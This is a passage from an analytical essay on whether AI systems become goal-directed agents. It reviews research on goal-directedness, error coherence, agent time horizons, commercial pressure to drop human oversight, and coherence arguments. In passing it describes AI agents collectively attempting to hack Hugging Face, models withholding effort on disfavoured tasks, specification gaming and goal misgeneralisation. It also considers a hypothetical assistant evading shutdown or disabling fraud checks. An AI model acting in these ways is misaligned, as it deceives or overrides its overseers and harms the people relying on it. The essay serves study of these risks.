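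so a mouse that wants cheese goes right. Now suppose an experimenter moves the cheese, so that it is on the right with probability only 0.1, and gives the mouse enough trials to learn this. The two chances swap, and the mouse should start going left. It should also start going left if the cheese stays where it was but the ice gets so bad that the mouse slips three times out of four. A clockwork mouse that always turns right would get just as much cheese as the real one in the original set-up, but it would keep turning right after either change. The experiments therefore show which mouse is an agent and also what it is after.

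By the same test, a thermostat on its own is not an agent. If someone rewired the heater so that it cooled the room, the thermostat would still switch it on when the room was cold. Its designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the thermostat and its design process together do count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues say much the same about reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for good results. The training process adapts if the system's actions have different consequences, but the finished system generally does not, because its behaviour is fixed.

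Language models complicate this because people can tell them about a change in words. If the shop told its coding assistant that the usual test command now deletes customer records, a good assistant would avoid the command without any retraining, so it would probably pass the test that the thermostat fails. But passing requires little. Kenton and colleagues say their definition is less demanding than some others, such as one that includes self-awareness and large-scale planning. Their mouse, which makes only one choice, would qualify as an agent.

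### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott and colleagues turned Dennett's idea into a number. They choose a possible goal and work out how a system pursuing it would behave at every level of competence, from random to perfect, while assuming as little else as possible. They then take the level that best predicts the real system and compare its predictions with pure chance. For a single decision with n options, the score is

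score = the highest value, over all levels of competence, of the average of [log P(action) − log(1/n)]

where P(action) is the probability that the prediction gave to what the system actually did. For a series of decisions, the differences are added up.

Another mouse provides the example. It can see whether the cheese is to its left or its right, each equally likely, and it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best prediction gives an 80 per cent probability to the move towards the cheese, for an average log probability of

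(0.8 × log 0.8) + (0.2 × log 0.2) = −0.50

Tossing a coin to predict the mouse would give log 0.5, or −0.69. The score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always went to the cheese would score 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options.

A high score means that the goal predicts the behaviour much better than chance does, not that the system is clever or dangerous. The maximum score grows with the number of decisions, so a mouse that found the cheese ten times running could score 6.9. A mouse that always ran away from the cheese would also score 0.69 on each choice, because wanting to avoid cheese predicts its behaviour equally well. Easy goals produce low scores even for perfect performance. When MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the target area in a simulated grid, the score of a system that always did the best thing fell, because more kinds of behaviour now reached the target.

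The result also depends on which goals the researchers test. If they leave out a goal that the system pursues, its score may be misleadingly low. Any completely predictable system, however, gets a perfect score if the goal tested is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think it would be uninformative to score a language model on the text it produces. For a system that takes instructions, they say the goal tested must include the instruction. Someone who measured only page speed would find little goal-directedness in an assistant that, as instructed, made pages faster for one customer and slower for another.

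The score does not always distinguish a final goal from a means to it. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can affect a later outcome only through an earlier one, it must appear at least as goal-directed towards the earlier one. An agent with goals for next week will therefore also appear goal-directed towards what happens tomorrow. Researchers can use this to look for long-term goals in short-term behaviour. But a system that protects its computing budget could score highly on that goal whether it wanted the budget as an end in itself or needed it for an assigned task.

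### Effort towards an assigned goal

A student who fails an exam may not have known the material or may not have tried. A test of goal-directedness for language models has to separate the same two explanations. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, did this by asking how much of its ability a model uses. The study, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, defines the score as

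goal-directedness = (actual result − random result) / (result with full use of ability − random result)

In one task, a model had to build the tallest possible tower from two of several simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimetres high. It could measure each block any number of times, but each measurement contained a random error. The researchers tested how well the model could measure by separately asking it to estimate one block's height. They then simulated how tall its towers would be if it always measured that carefully. As an example with invented figures, if random choices gave towers averaging 15 centimetres, full use of ability gave 17.5, and the model's actual towers averaged 17, its score would be (17 − 15) / (17.5 − 15), or 0.8.

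Another task was to divide the blocks into two towers as equal in height as possible. In a harder version, the model also had to build the towers, with a 20 per cent chance that any action would be replaced by a random one and a 20 per cent chance that an irrelevant passage from Wikipedia would appear. A final task combined everything. The researchers tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, running each one 30 times on every task with three, four and five blocks.

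Most models did not fully use their abilities. Every one of them took fewer measurements per block when measuring was only a step in a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for instance, measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and went ahead without doing so, and its towers came out uneven. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full effort. Encouraging a model to "really go for it" helped only somewhat. The models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks, which suggests the score reflects something about each model and not just the details of one task.

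These models are from 2025 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The study also tested only the goal in the prompt. Everitt and colleagues note that developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short, which would conflict with measuring a block 20 times. A low score could therefore mean that a model pursues goals weakly or that it is also pursuing a different goal, and this difference matters to someone worried about misalignment.

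Other researchers have tested how long models keep to an assigned goal. In *Technical Report* (2025), a study of goal drift, all the agents strayed further from their goal when the task was long and required them to adapt, and when their environment pressured them to do something else. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a simulated hedge fund in which more recent models kept to the goal of maximising profit despite such pressure. But when the researchers first gave them the record of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often continued in the same wrong direction. Persistence seems to have improved, but a model that picks up its aims from whatever it has just read still doesn't fit the picture of a machine with one fixed purpose well.

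### Consistent and inconsistent errors

Two archers can both miss the target in different ways. One puts every arrow a foot to the left, and the other scatters arrows all around. Hägele and colleagues, several of them at Anthropic or on its fellowship programme, applied this distinction to AI errors. A misaligned agent should be like the first archer, missing in the same direction each time. They split a model's error on a task into two parts:

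error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much its answers differ from each other. They call the share of the error that comes from variance "incoherence". A score of 0 means the model makes the same mistakes every time, and 1 means its mistakes are all inconsistent.

The researchers usually gave a model each question at least 30 times. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family, and the tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. The more a model reasoned or the more actions it took, the more incoherent its errors became. Longer attempts at the same question were also more incoherent than shorter ones, with similar accuracy, so the difficulty of the questions doesn't fully explain the pattern. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions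 but tended to be less coherent on the hardest, although that second trend was noisy.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. If they are right, Ana's case is weaker even if agents become common, because an AI would have to act coherently over many steps to take power. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several attempts at a question reduced incoherence, but they note that an agent acting in the real world usually cannot undo an action and try again.

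The evidence about model size has a serious problem. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, show that if a model's most common answer is correct, the incoherence formula counts nearly all its error as variance, however rare its mistakes are. A model that gives the right answer eight times out of nine scores 1.0 for incoherence, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and the right answer once scores 0.125.

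For a set of multiple-choice questions, the score is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual one, divided by the number that are wrong. Suppose two models answer 100 questions ten times each. The small model always gives the same wrong answer to 50 questions and answers each of the other 50 wrong once. It has 50 unusual answers and 550 wrong ones, for a score of 0.09. The large model answers 60 questions correctly every time and each of the other 40 wrong once. It has 40 unusual answers and 40 wrong ones, so it scores 1.0 despite being more accurate and more consistent.

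Graham and colleagues applied four other measures of inconsistency to three families of models, using the hardest fifth of a general-knowledge test. In every family, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest, so the finding that larger models are less coherent on hard questions looks doubtful. The finding about longer reasoning is more robust, because the flaw in the formula should tend to lower the score on hard questions, where a model's usual answer is more often wrong, and so does not obviously explain a rise in the score.

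Errors on test questions are only distantly related to the pursuit of goals. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a critical post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the paper moves between its technical sense of "incoherence" and the ordinary one. A student who guesses at random in a physics exam makes incoherent errors in the technical sense, but may still have a stable long-term goal, such as becoming a doctor. The experiments also measure errors against answers that the researchers set, so they are about assigned goals. Hägele and colleagues expect consistent errors to dominate if developers train a capable model on the wrong objective, which many people who fear misalignment think will happen.

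Graham and colleagues tried to measure coherence more directly by looking for contradictions. They asked each model 175 clear questions, 20 times each, including what it would do if it found a way to copy itself beyond its developers' control. Another AI model sorted the answers to each question into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic averaged 1.06 positions per question, while a model that the researchers had trained to write insecure code averaged about 2.4. The researchers warn that a low average does not prove a model is coherent, because they chose questions on which contradictions would be hard to excuse. A model may also consistently say it would do one thing but then do another.

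### Looking for goals that nobody assigned

Researchers have found that language models give consistent answers when asked to choose between outcomes, such as saving lives in one country or another. Developers did not intend some of these preferences, which could be a sign that the models have goals of their own. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models would work harder for the outcomes the models preferred.

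Researchers first ranked the preferences of seven models, and the rankings correctly predicted 94 per cent of new choices. They then asked the models to write essays, grant summaries and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese. The prompt said that if the work won a competition, a sponsor would pay for a particular outcome, which was sometimes one the model ranked high and sometimes one it ranked low. A panel of other AI models compared the results without knowing which outcome each piece was written for. Work done for a preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. Work done when the prompt urged the model to do well won 76.8 per cent of comparisons with work from the ordinary prompt, so the models could do better work and the judges could detect the improvement.

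This is fairly good evidence that a consistent ranking need not be a goal in the sense that matters for risk. It isn't conclusive, because the models may not have treated the prize as real, and a goal could affect something other than the quality of the prose. One result points the other way. When success would fund something harmful, the work won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons with work that had no sponsor. The models apparently held back effort for a reason the user had not given them. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to oppose, so this may be a goal assigned by the developer instead of the user, a difference that would be hidden by calling it the model's "own".

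A habit can also look like a goal that nobody assigned. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested an OpenAI model, GPT-OSS-20B, in simulated mazes. When a locked door blocked the route, the model fetched the key and got through every time. When the researchers removed the door but left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. Habit is the likelier explanation, since keys usually matter in puzzles, but someone who saw only those runs might conclude that the model wanted keys.

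Looking inside a model may help where behaviour is ambiguous. Arghal and colleagues trained small programs to read the maze model's internal activity and recovered a rough map of where the model and its target were, along with some of the model's planned moves. The moves it made were broadly consistent with this map. This makes it possible to tell whether a model that heads the wrong way has misjudged where the target is or is heading for something else. Looking inside also matters for safety, since a system with the wrong goal might behave well during testing. So far, though, the method has located an assigned goal in a simple maze, which is much easier than finding an unknown one.

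A model can also choose a goal because someone asks it to. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task*, Molinaro, August and colleagues (2026) had five models and a group of people set their own goals while learning. The people explored gradually and differed from one another. Most models either kept exploiting the first solution they found or did surprisingly badly. Choosing well here would make a model more useful for open-ended work, but it would still be choosing because someone told it to.

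### When people disagree only about the word

*Math for AI safety* uses an incident from July 2026 to answer the objection that software cannot have goals and that the goal always belongs to the person operating it. Hundreds of AI agents took up the goal of hacking Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models, after another AI agent, rather than a human, gave them that goal. Whether to call the goal assigned is partly a matter of definition, because each agent got it from somewhere else but no person wanted it. The people running the website needed to know what the agents would do next, which did not depend on what the goal was called.

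Ana and Ben could have the same kind of disagreement about the shop's coding assistant. Ana calls it an agent because it plans and acts all night, while Ben calls it a tool because it does only what people ask. To find out whether they really disagree, someone could ask them both what the assistant would do if an employee tried to shut it down halfway through the job, or if the quickest way to speed up the page was to switch off the fraud checks. If they make the same predictions, they disagree only about the word. But if Ana expects it to get around the shutdown and Ben expects it to stop, they have a substantive disagreement about how it will behave.

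A verbal difference can still distort the numbers behind a risk estimate. Ben gave a credence of 0.1 to strong incentives to build agents and 0.8 to the difficulty of aligning them. Suppose he learns that Carlsmith's definition, which requires planning and an understanding of power, would include more capable versions of the coding assistant. He expects companies to want millions of those, so he raises the first number to 0.8. But he had imagined something much wilder when he said that agents were hard to align, and he thinks these assistants would be easy to align, so he lowers the second to 0.1. Both numbers now match Carol's, though Ben still estimates the risk at 1.3 per cent and expects the same future as before.

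## Why companies build agents, and how far they are used

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern Branwen argues that people will choose agents over tools almost wherever they can. He gives the example of a navigation program, which tells drivers where to turn when they want to be taken to their destination. He was responding to Holden Karnofsky's suggestion that AI could be both useful and safe if it only gave information and left people to act on it. Gwern thinks this arrangement would not last. He argues that agents are worth more to their owners because they finish the job, and that they also become more intelligent because they can choose what to learn from. If he is right, Ben is wrong to expect few agents.

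### The cost of keeping a person involved

Some programs trade stocks within fractions of a second. Gwern points out that if a person has to oversee the trades and accounts for half of the delay, even an infinitely fast program could only double the overall speed. In general, if the person takes up a fraction h of the total time, improving the program can never make the whole process more than 1/h times as fast. As the program gets faster, the person takes up a larger fraction of the total time, so better AI gives companies more reason to remove people.

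An online shop that uses AI to handle refund requests shows what this does to a company's costs, with invented figures. The AI takes one minute over each request, at a cost of $0.10. An employee then spends three minutes checking the decision, which costs $1.50 at $30 an hour. The AI makes a mistake in one request out of 100, an average mistake costs the shop $50, and the employee catches four mistakes out of five. The average cost of a request is

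with checking: 0.10 + 1.50 + (0.01 × 0.2 × 50) = $1.70

without checking: 0.10 + (0.01 × 50) = $0.60

A rival that stops checking the AI's work saves $1.10 per request and answers customers in one minute instead of four. If a new version of the AI needs only six seconds, the rival answers 31 times as fast as the first shop, which still spends three minutes checking. The first shop must then stop checking too or accept being slower and more expensive.

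Checking pays for itself only if

chance of a mistake × share of mistakes caught × cost of a mistake > cost of checking

With these figures, keeping the employee is worthwhile only if the average mistake costs more than $187.50. A jeweller might therefore keep the employee, at least until the AI improves. If the AI made only one mistake in 1,000 requests, the threshold would rise to $1,875. A shop could also check only the largest refunds, or limit how much the AI can pay out. Competition pushes companies to stop approving routine steps, but it doesn't have to remove people altogether.

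The calculation includes only the costs the shop itself pays. If an AI's mistakes mostly harm people who cannot claim compensation, its owner has much less reason to pay for checking.

People may also become worse at checking. In "advanced chess", a person and a chess program play as a team. At first, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program suggested moves and the person picked between them. Gwern writes that by around 2007, teams increasingly won because the person on the other team made a mistake, sometimes one as trivial as clicking on the wrong square. In the shop, the employee would similarly catch fewer of the AI's mistakes and sometimes overrule a correct decision.

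Carlsmith also expects pressure towards full automation, because slower humans will increasingly hold back what AI systems can do. Gwern accepts that laws, fear of rare disasters and worry that many copies of a system could fail at once may slow or even stop the adoption of agents, but he thinks the commercial pressure will remain.

### How acting can make a system more intelligent

Gwern argues that even people who only want answers might do better with an agent, because choosing actions helps a system learn. Suppose engineers want to know at what temperature, between 0 and 1,000 degrees, a seal fails. A system that tests random temperatures needs roughly a thousand tests to find the answer to within about a degree. A system that chooses its own tests can try 500 degrees first, then 250 or 750 depending on the result, and keep halving the range. Ten tests are enough, because halving 1,000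 ten times leaves less than one. Gwern cites a result of this kind for simple problems, where letting a system choose its examples cuts the number it needs to reduce its error to ε from roughly 1/ε to roughly log(1/ε).

For some skills, a system that cannot act might never see a useful example. A robot arm that moves at random will almost never pick up a cup, so a record of random movements contains little information about how to do it. A robot that can act on its best guess, see how close it came and try again will improve. AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves of human Go players and then played against itself. Gwern says this self-play took it from professional to superhuman strength.

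These examples support a weaker conclusion than the one that should worry Ben. A laboratory system that chooses the next temperature makes decisions, but it has no use for money or influence and no way to get them. Most of Gwern's examples are like this, such as choosing which photographs to learn from or how long to work on a hard question. Language models also gained much of their ability by predicting a fixed collection of text that they didn't choose. Companies have since added reinforcement learning, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) credits it with recent gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. That fits Gwern's argument, but it doesn't show whether the method will work as well where nobody can check the answer quickly.

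Carlsmith's case for agents rests more on the work people want done. Planning is especially useful in complicated, unfamiliar situations that allow little trial and error, such as launching a product or running a political campaign. *AGI isn't just a technology*, a post that endorses Gwern's argument, adds that agents can set themselves subgoals. Someone organising a wedding, for example, works backwards from the date to sending the invitations and booking a hall. A system that could not do this would need a person to break every large job into steps.

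Agents might also be the cheapest kind of AI to develop, even for work that does not require them. Companies lack good training data for many tasks, so they may prefer a single system that can learn new tasks from a few examples over a separate system for each task. Carlsmith suggests that the best way to make such a system could be to train an agent in many different situations and then adapt it. He also notes that training on large amounts of internet text makes it hard to keep a system ignorant of its own strategic situation.

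Carlsmith does not think these arguments are decisive. Translating a letter or classifying a protein doesn't seem to require an agent, at least at the level AI had reached when he wrote in 2021, and specialised systems may be better at many other jobs. He also thinks people have a poor record of predicting that a machine will need some human ability because humans use it for the same task. If agents had no special advantage at the work people care about, he would find that a substantial source of comfort.

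### The length of task an agent can complete

The research organisation METR measures AI models' time horizons on a set of software tasks. A model's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists time horizons of about 4 minutes for GPT-4 (released in March 2023), 3 hours for GPT-5 (August 2025) and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026).

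The last of these surprised even people who follow the subject closely. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited a forecast she had made that January, when the best model could manage tasks of about five hours. Her median guess for the end of the year was 24 hours. Within weeks, one new model achieved more than a third of that increase, and by March she thought her forecast had been much too conservative.

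Succeeding half the time is not good enough for most work that nobody checks. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives METR's estimates for an 80 per cent success rate as well, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the length falls from 12 hours to about 70 minutes. Both numbers come from one fitted curve, roughly

odds of success = (h / t)^b

where t is the length of the task, h is the length at which the model succeeds half the time, and b describes how quickly success falls off. At 80 per cent the odds are 4 to 1, so 4 = (720 / 70)^b in minutes, and b is about 0.6. For the model to succeed nine times out of ten, the curve implies that tasks could take a person no more than about 18 minutes.

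That last figure may be badly wrong, because the curve is based on the assumption that tasks get steadily harder as they get longer. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) tested this assumption on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks that took people 30 minutes were hardly more difficult for AI than tasks that took them 2 minutes, but beyond 30 minutes difficulty did rise with length. Going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks was therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour tasks, though both are tenfold increases.

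The estimates for the best models are also very uncertain. METR (2026) doubled the number of tasks lasting eight hours or more, but only to 31 out of 228. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest of these, which left METR with little evidence of its limit, and Lee reports a 95 per cent confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for its time horizon. The trend is more certain than the estimates for individual models. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do each task and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

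A more basic problem is that METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* highlights several differences that METR itself had listed. A computer scores every task, no task involves other agents, and few carry a severe penalty for mistakes. An employee who has to persuade two departments to agree on a budget works under quite different conditions.

METR addressed part of this criticism in November 2026 with *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reported results from a set with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America, but models did less well when the work required judgment. An agent that can write software for hours may therefore still need a person to decide which software is worth writing. When METR asked models to design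 new tests for AI systems, its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Agents inside AI laboratories

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) puts the success rate of the company's coding agents at 46 per cent for ordinary research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success depended heavily on the type of work. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring a model's training, but only 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models.

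In October, the median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of these agents a day, at the prices OpenAI charges customers. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, adds that agents' daily working time per researcher had grown from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 workdays. More than two-thirds of the researchers ran at least four agents at once. In a survey of 101 research staff, the median respondent would have given up 40 per cent of their team's headcount to keep the agents for three months.

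OpenAI, which sells agents, reported all of these numbers itself. It also warns that its staff may have given agents different tasks as the models improved, so the rising success rates do not measure the models alone. Still, the heavy use is hard to dismiss as marketing, because these researchers chose to use agents for work they could have done themselves.

Anthropic let an outside group, METR, spend 11 weeks investigating its use of AI. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI by October 2026. Human researchers were still in control and mainly used the models as assistants, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would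 soon matter more.

Staff with access to the most capable internal model said in interviews and informal polls that it made them about 12 times as productive. That is hard to reconcile with progress that only doubled, unless they overestimated the benefit or something else was holding the research back. Readers also cannot check METR's reasoning in detail because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

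In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses laboratories' figures to argue that agents are much less capable than METR's chart suggests. He calculates that they succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure for unclear instructions and faulty tools. Estimates for the best models, extrapolated from METR's results, are 41 times as long as the Google figure and 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure. Part of the gap arises because METR times people with general programming skills, while an expert in the particular field might finish in a tenth of the time. Accounting for this could reduce the OpenAI gap from 33 times to about three.

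Naam's numbers are compatible with OpenAI's, because an agent can complete nearly half of three-hour tasks and still be dependable only on 15-minute ones. Such an agent will help a researcher who can quickly see whether an experiment worked a lot, and much more than it will help a bank that has to be right every time.

### Agents in other companies

*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) reports the latest results of the consultancy McKinsey's annual survey of companies about AI. Among respondents from organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, 40 per cent said they were scaling agents, meaning that they had gone beyond trials, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Among smaller organisations, the share stayed at 22 per cent.

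Only 37 per cent of respondents said AI had affected their organisation's operating profit, about the same as the year before. The question covered every kind of AI, so it does not measure the effect of agents alone. But if agents were already saving companies as much as the shop saved in the refund example, more respondents would probably have noticed. Some companies may be adopting agents to copy their rivals or to prepare for better systems, and could later abandon them. One in five respondents said the cost of running AI had limited their use of it.

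Deloitte, another consultancy, surveyed 501 senior business leaders in the United States between April and June 2026. Fifteen per cent had many agents working together at full scale, 43 per cent were expanding their use and 42 per cent were still testing a few, according to News Anyway's *Most Businesses Struggle with Agentic AI Adoption, Deloitte Survey Finds* (2026). Seven in ten named difficulty in trusting and governing agents as an obstacle, but 61 per cent believed that by 2030 agents would run most of their processes with little or no human involvement. McKinsey and Deloitte both advise companies on adopting AI, so neither is a neutral observer, though Deloitte's figures on present use are not favourable to the technology.

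If the competition argument is right, companies will gradually stop asking people to approve what agents do. A survey by VentureBeat, a technology news site, suggests a move in the other direction (Plumb, 2026, *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes*). It asked organisations that use autonomous agents whether they let the agents change live software without human review. The share that already allowed some such changes, or planned to within a year, fell from 75 per cent in July to 56 per cent in August. A drop that large in one month may partly reflect who answered, and more than half is still a large share. But the drop is consistent with the refund calculation, in which a company has good reason to bring the employee back if it discovers that its agents make more mistakes than it thought, or more expensive ones.

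### What is left of Ben's forecast

Ben put the chance of strong incentives to build agents at 10 per cent. That is hard to defend when two-fifths of large companies say they are scaling up their use of agents and AI researchers would rather lose colleagues than their agents. His ranking would change if his estimate rose above 23 per cent, as long as he still thought agents were very hard to align. He could reply that Carlsmith's premise requires more than today's products, since an agent that handles refunds does not need to understand political power. But companies also want AI to negotiate, plan strategy and manage other agents, and a system that does those things well would probably have to understand political power.

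Companies want agents that pursue the goals they are assigned. A shop might want an agent to handle refunds, but would be alarmed to find it working on a project of its own. In the discussion under *AGI isn't just a technology*, one commenter accepts that language models will use any tools they are given, but sees no sign that they want to change the world. Another replies that people began connecting the models to tools almost as soon as they could, exactly as one would expect from Gwern's argument. Both can be right, because sales figures show what customers want a system to do, not whether it also acquires goals that nobody gave it.

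Ben might also retreat to a narrower forecast, in which agents do routine work everywhere while people, helped by tools, make the decisions that confer real power. Deloitte's finding that many of the most advanced adopters used agents for low-risk jobs supports him. Research at the AI laboratories is a harder case for him, because it is one of the most powerful uses of AI and agents already do much of it. OpenAI's staff said that the main ideas behind its recent models still came mostly from people. But one specialist, who thought he was still the better judge of which ideas deserved attention, was not at all sure that this would last. If that advantage disappears, a person who approves every idea will slow a laboratory down just as the employee slowed the shop. Ben would then have to explain why laboratories would keep that person. They might do so to avoid mistakes, if they expect to bear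 enough of the resulting harm themselves.

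## Whether goals arise in systems not designed to have them

So far, Ben's forecast has depended on what companies want. But a company that wanted only a tool might still end up with an agent, if goals appear in capable systems without anyone putting them there. People who expect this usually argue that a system without consistent goals will waste whatever it values, that training on results rewards planning, or that a program that learns to predict human writing also learns to act like someone with aims.

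### Preferences that go in circles

Suppose a travel assistant will pay $1 to swap its hotel booking for one it prefers. It prefers the mountains to the seaside, the city to the mountains, and the seaside to the city. It starts with a room at the seaside, and a trader offers it a room in the mountains, then one in the city, then its old room at the seaside. It accepts each time, so it ends up with the room it started with and $3 less. After 100 rounds it has lost $300. Philosophers call this a money pump.

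An assistant that ranked the rooms would be safe. If it put the seaside first, the city second and the mountains last, it would refuse the first offer. It could also give the rooms scores, or utilities, of 10, 6 and 0, which would help it deal with uncertainty. A booking with an equal chance of turning out to be at the seaside or in the mountains has an expected utility of

(0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 0) = 5

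so the assistant should prefer a definite room in the city. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that if someone's choices between gambles meet a few conditions, one of which is that they never go in circles, then there is some set of utilities for which that person always picks the option with the highest expected utility.

The next step in the argument about AI is that an advanced system will notice when it gives up things it values and gets nothing in return, and will change its choices until this stops. It will then be maximising expected utility. A system that always acts to get more of something seems to have a goal, even if its developers never gave it one.

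The alignment researcher Rohin Shah replied that a utility function can fit any behaviour. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains his point that, whatever a system has done, some utility function rates that exact history above every other. The travel assistant might value the swaps themselves, in which case its $300 bought 300 things it valued, much as people pay to ride a carousel that returns them to where they started. A robot that twitches forever also maximises a utility function, one that ranks twitching forever above everything else.

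Shah's reply matters because instrumental convergence depends on what a system has preferences about. Money and power are usually useful to a system that cares how the world turns out, but the twitching robot would gain nothing from them. The theorem applies equally to both systems, so it cannot show which kind people will build.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts that Shah's argument is technically sound but objects that it misses an important connection between coherence and goals. One possible connection is simplicity. A utility function for the twitching robot might have to list every twitch, while a much shorter one would describe Dennett's chess program. But applying this test requires observing the behaviour first, and the theorem doesn't predict what that behaviour will be.

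Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that Shah's conclusion is too weak. She calls a system goal-directed if it consistently does whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. A force towards such behaviour can exist even if logic doesn't guarantee it. Suppose the travel assistant cares about good holidays, but inconsistently. Its circular swaps use up money that could have paid for better rooms, so both the assistant and its developers have a reason to remove the inconsistency. The repaired assistant will pursue good holidays more effectively. The twitching robot has no such reason to change. The force therefore acts on systems that already care somewhat about outcomes, and how far it pushes them depends on where they start.

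Some philosophers reject an earlier step in the argument, from avoiding losses to maximising expected utility. Elliott Thornley points out that a system might have no preference between two things without regarding them as equally good. Suppose the assistant can't compare the seaside with the city, but prefers a seaside room with breakfast to the same room without. It swaps the seaside room with breakfast for the city, then swaps the city for the seaside room without breakfast. Neither swap goes against its preferences, but it ends up with a room it likes less than the one it started with. Thornley proposes a rule that the system never choose anything worse than an option it has already turned down. The assistant would then refuse the second swap, and so avoid this loss without having to rank the seaside against the city.

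A defender of the original argument could reply that, after enough swaps, an assistant following this rule will look as though it has a complete ranking, but that ranking would depend on which offers came first, unlike the single fixed goal in the usual story about misaligned AI. Thornley has proposed using such gaps in preferences for safety, by training agents to have no preference between earlier and later shutdown. Adam Bales also concludes that the step from avoiding exploitation to maximising expected utility fails. David Thorstad has raised similar doubts about a different set of theorems, which people use to argue that AI systems will seek power.

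The critics make the stronger case about what the theorem proves. It describes how a system with preferences about outcomes should choose, so showing that AI will have such preferences requires other evidence. The most obvious source is how people train AI.

### Training on results

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour produced good results. If planning produces better results than habit, training can create a planner even though nobody designed one.

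Suppose a company trains a robot to carry parcels across a warehouse with 20 doors and rewards it only for arriving. If the same doors are always open, the robot can learn one sequence of turns. If each door is open or shut at random, there are just over a million (2²⁰) possible layouts. The robot can't practise a route for each one, but it will succeed in nearly all of them if it learns a map and how to search it for an open path. Varied tasks and rewards for results therefore favour planning, and the developers may only find out afterwards that the robot has learned to plan.

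One of Carlsmith's reasons to expect agents is that goals may arise in systems not designed to have them, which he calls "byproducts of sophistication". He suggests that a sufficiently sophisticated system might learn to plan even from a task that seems unrelated to agency, such as predicting text. The planned moves that Arghal and colleagues found inside a language model only partly support this suggestion, because the researchers had told the model to reach a target.

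The goal the robot learns to plan for is less certain. If every parcel in training went to a door with a green sign, then "reach the right door", "reach the green sign" and "make the computer record an arrival" would all have earned the same reward. Training can't distinguish between aims that always earn the same reward, which is how goal misgeneralisation can arise.

Hadshar found strong evidence of a related problem, specification gaming, in which a system satisfies the literal objective without achieving what its designers wanted. OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The program learned to circle and hit the same targets, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, and never finished the race. In another experiment Hadshar describes, more capable systems strayed further from the intended goal than less capable ones when the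 reward was wrong, and behavior sometimes changed very suddenly as capability increased.

But the boat is weak evidence of a goal, because it may have learned movements that happened to score well, with no plan to hit targets. Moving the targets, like moving the mouse's cheese, would help settle this. Hadshar's examples mostly come from simple environments like this one, and the researchers she interviewed in 2023 based their worries more on arguments than on experiments. One put the balance at about 60 to 40, but said he was more or less making the numbers up.

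Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* describes how training on tasks might lead a more capable system to "want" to succeed at its current task, to do the kinds of things that brought success before, and to gain abilities that make it more successful in general. A company could assign the first aim deliberately and get the other two along with it. The third is the most worrying, because it could outlast the task and is useful for almost anything.

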